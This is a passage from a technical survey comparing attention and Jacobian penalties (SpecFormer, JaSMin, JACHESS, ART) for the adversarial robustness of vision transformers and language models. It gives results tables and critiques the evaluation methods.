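$$N(N+1)\,(\lVert X \rVert_F + \delta)^2\,\big(\lVert W_V \rVert_2 \lVert W_Q \rVert_2 \lVert W_K \rVert_2 + \lVert W_V \rVert_2\big).$$

In the example with tokens 0 and 10, the true Jacobian norm is 25.5. The bound of Yudin and colleagues gives 101, and the SpecFormer bound gives 1,200 as $\delta$ approaches zero. The SpecFormer formula also fails for inputs close to zero, because it approaches zero while the Jacobian of attention, which then averages the tokens, has norm $\lVert W_V \rVert_2$.

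The bound motivates a simple penalty, the sum of the squared spectral norms of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ over all heads and layers. The norms are estimated with one step of power iteration per training step. Hu and colleagues found that adding the penalty made ordinary training take 1.5 times as long.

The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on smaller datasets, including Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows three comparisons without adversarial training. All attacks have an L∞ size of 2/255. ConViT is a transformer with some features of a convolutional network.

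| Network and dataset | Training | Unaltered | PGD, two steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.97% | 31.88% | 9.12% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | SpecFormer | 96.51% | 52.91% | 10.39% |
| ConViT-S, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.54% | 38.63% | 22.64% |
| ConViT-S, CIFAR-10 | SpecFormer | 95.58% | 57.74% | 21.01% |
| ViT-B, Imagenette | Ordinary | 98.40% | 52.60% | 11.60% |
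| ViT-B, Imagenette | SpecFormer | 99.80% | 58.40% | 20.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the measured gain is about 20 points under two-step PGD, but under AutoAttack one network gains 1.3 points and the other loses 1.6. Most of the apparent improvement comes from the weakness of the two-step PGD attack. The gain on Imagenette is more substantial.

The same tests included LipsFormer's redesigned attention. On CIFAR-10 with the ViT-B architecture, its accuracy was 83.32% on unaltered pictures and 8.26% under AutoAttack, both lower than with ordinary attention. Pretrained weights may not suit a redesigned layer, which would put LipsFormer at a disadvantage.

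Hu and colleagues also added their penalty to adversarial training and tested at a perturbation size of 8/255. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.70% to 87.22%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.27% to 48.80%. On CIFAR-100, both fell, with accuracy under AutoAttack dropping from 26.14% to 22.80%. Results for the smallest networks are hard to interpret because many have higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD (47.07% and 31.90% for one network). AutoAttack should be the stronger attack at the same perturbation size, so the settings may have differed.

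### JaSMin: a penalty on the attention distribution

SpecFormer penalises only the weight matrices, whereas JaSMin, the method of Yudin and colleagues, penalises only how attention is distributed across tokens. Its first version adds up the largest value of $\log g_1$ in each head and layer. Lowering this sum pushes attention either towards an even spread or towards a single token. Concentrating attention on a single token can lower the sum without limit, since $\log g_1$ goes to minus infinity as that token's share of the attention approaches 1.

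The second version replaces $g_1$ with the ratio $g_1/g_k$, where $g_k = p_{(k)}(1 - p_{(k)} + p_{(k+1)})$ and $k$ is a chosen number such as 10. The ratio is smallest when the $k$ largest weights are equal, so minimising it favours an even spread. Keeping the ratio small also limits sensitivity, because the $k$-th largest weight cannot exceed $1/k$. If the ratio is at most $\gamma$, then $g_1$ is at most $\gamma/k$. With $k = 10$ and $\gamma = 2$, the softmax Jacobian has a norm of at most 0.2. This version does not work directly in language models that let each token attend only to earlier ones, because the first tokens have fewer than $k$ nonzero weights and the ratio becomes infinite.

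Both versions can stop $W_Q$ and $W_K$ from learning if they make the softmax Jacobian very small, because this Jacobian also appears in the derivatives of attention with respect to those matrices.

Yudin and colleagues compared JaSMin with SpecFormer on ViT-B, using the same training setup for both. They ran PGD with four steps and a size of 4/255, and AutoAttack with ten steps and a size of 2/255.

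| Training | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: PGD | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack | Imagenette: clean | Imagenette: PGD | Imagenette: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.05% | 13.11% | 2.10% | 98.00% | 15.13% | 6.86% |
| SpecFormer | 90.06% | 12.61% | 3.05% | 98.12% | 15.98% | 7.31% |
| JaSMin, $g_1$ | 88.83% | 18.90% | 3.62% | – | – | – |
| JaSMin, ratio | 91.08% | 15.47% | 2.45% | 97.07% | 20.67% | 10.62% |

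JaSMin did better than SpecFormer under PGD on both datasets, but all the networks remained easy to fool. AutoAttack usually takes 100 steps, so even these low figures may be too high. The comparison also casts doubt on SpecFormer's ability to improve clean accuracy. In its original test on CIFAR-100, the penalty raised ViT-B's clean accuracy from 78.24% to 85.73%. Here the ordinary network was already 91% accurate, and the penalty lowered its accuracy by one percentage point.

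JaSMin considerably reduced the Jacobian norm of the whole network after its first layer, while SpecFormer hardly changed the average. Luo and colleagues class JaSMin as Jacobian norm minimisation, but it acts on only one factor in a bound on one type of layer. The fully connected layers, the first layer and $W_V$ can still have large norms. The gradient penalty on the Swin Transformer covers the whole path from the pixels to the loss, which may explain why it achieved so much more than JaSMin.

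### Language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), so its output has no derivative with respect to the text. Penalties are applied to derivatives with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the network. This substitute is imperfect because an attacker who replaces a word swaps its embedding for a different one, while a derivative describes only the effect of small changes. Training can also lower the penalty without any benefit. For example, doubling all the embeddings and halving the weights applied to them halves the derivatives but leaves the network's answer to every text the same.

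JACHESS, by Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, penalises slope and curvature at every layer:

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \Big( \lVert J_k \rVert_F + \sum_{d} \lVert H_{k,d} \rVert_F \Big).$$

Here $J_k$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$'s output with respect to the embeddings, and $H_{k,d}$ is the Hessian of coordinate $d$ of that output. Computing all the Hessians would take too long, so the method samples about ten coordinates per layer and estimates the norms with random vectors, much as Hoffman and colleagues did for image classifiers. The penalty needs no labels. In the most successful version, training alternates between the ordinary loss on labelled texts and the penalty on 1,000 unlabelled ones, which adds roughly 22% to the training time.

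JACHESS mainly improved accuracy on ordinary text. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, it raised the average score of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 86.8 to 89.5. Without the curvature term, the average was 87.3. A Jacobian penalty on the logits alone, also with unlabelled text, gave 86.3, slightly less than ordinary fine-tuning.

Jukić and Šnajder tested robustness by adding random noise to the embeddings and by replacing tokens with a marker for unknown words. With 20% of tokens replaced, Llama 2 scored 82.9 with JACHESS and 78.6 without it. This 4.3-point lead is larger than the 2.7-point lead on intact text, so the penalty added some robustness. For OPT-6.7B, a model of similar size, the lead was 2.6 points with or without the replacements, and all of it could come from better general accuracy. The experiments included no adversarial attack.

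*ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), by contrast, was designed to defend against attacks. It defines a table with one entry for each pair of an attention output and an input coordinate. Each entry is an upper bound on the derivative of that output with respect to that coordinate over a whole set of inputs, and the penalty is the sum of all entries. The algorithm finds these bounds by tracking the range of every intermediate value through the attention formula.

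BERT, an older language model, was fine-tuned on film reviews (IMDB) and on questions paired with sentences that may answer them (QNLI). The TextFooler attack replaces words with synonyms, BERT-Attack uses a language model to generate replacements, and TextBugger also makes spelling changes.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
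| IMDB | ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| QNLI | Ordinary | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| QNLI | ART | 90.7% | 64.5% | 43.4% | 42.3% |

These gains are far larger than those of the other attention penalties, but there are reasons for caution. A round of training on IMDB took 4.52 minutes with ART and 4.48 minutes without it, although the Jacobian of a single BERT attention head has about 3.2 billion entries for a text of 256 tokens. The training must therefore have used an approximation that takes less computation. Also, when the penalty weight was varied, most settings had a clean accuracy above 99.6% on IMDB, which is inconsistent with the 91.9% in the main result.

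The certificates are doubtful too. Bouri and colleagues report that 99.4% of IMDB predictions cannot change within an L2 distance of 0.1 in embedding space, but they approximate the sensitivity from gradients, so the figure is not proven. They also wrongly state that the largest entry of the table is a Lipschitz constant under L∞. For the function $x_1 + x_2$, both entries are 1, but raising both inputs by 1 raises the output by 2. The correct value is the largest sum of entries for any one output.

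The image tests of ART used only FGSM and two-step PGD, and SpecFormer looked much better under these attacks than under AutoAttack. Bouri and colleagues give the attack size as 8/255, but their figures for the competing methods are identical to those Hu and colleagues measured at 2/255, so the two sets of results may refer to attacks of different sizes.

### Which results can be compared

Each letter in the next table marks a group of networks that the same researchers trained and tested under matching conditions. Groups A to C come from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, D and E from Hu and colleagues, F from Yudin and colleagues, G from Bouri and colleagues and H from Jukić and Šnajder.

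| Group | Architecture and data | Training | Attack | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Swin, ImageNet | Gradient penalty | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| A | Swin, ImageNet | Adversarial training | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 77.20% | 56.12% |
| B | ResNet-50 with ReLU, ImageNet | Gradient penalty | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| B | ResNet-50 with GELU, ImageNet | Gradient penalty | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 60.34% | 30.00% |
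| B | ResNet-50 with GELU, ImageNet | Adversarial training | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| C | 18-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | Gradient penalty | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 77.74% | 39.60% |
| C | 18-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 69.81% | 42.05% |
| D | ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | AutoAttack, 2/255 | 78.24% | 5.91% |
| D | ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | SpecFormer | AutoAttack, 2/255 | 85.73% | 6.58% |
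| E | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 82.70% | 48.27% |
| E | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training and SpecFormer | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 87.22% | 48.80% |
| F | ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | AutoAttack, 2/255, ten steps | 91.05% | 2.10% |
| F | ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | SpecFormer | AutoAttack, 2/255, ten steps | 90.06% | 3.05% |
| F | ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | JaSMin, $g_1$ | AutoAttack, 2/255, ten steps | 88.83% | 3.62% |
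| G | BERT, IMDB | Ordinary | TextFooler | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| G | BERT, IMDB | ART | TextFooler | 91.9% | 85.3% |
| H | Llama 2, GLUE | Ordinary | 20% of tokens replaced, no attack | 86.8 | 78.6 |
| H | Llama 2, GLUE | JACHESS | 20% of tokens replaced, no attack | 89.5 | 82.9 |

Training methods can be compared directly only between rows with the same letter. Groups A and B share a dataset and an attack, but the Swin Transformer trained for twice as many rounds and with a different penalty weight, so the gap of more than 20 points between them cannot be attributed to architecture alone. Groups D and F are listed with the same architecture, dataset and attack size, yet their ordinary networks differ by 13 points in clean accuracy, far more than any penalty changed robust accuracy in either group. The certified accuracies of networks such as LipNeXt cannot be compared with the table's results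 because they are guarantees against L2 changes.
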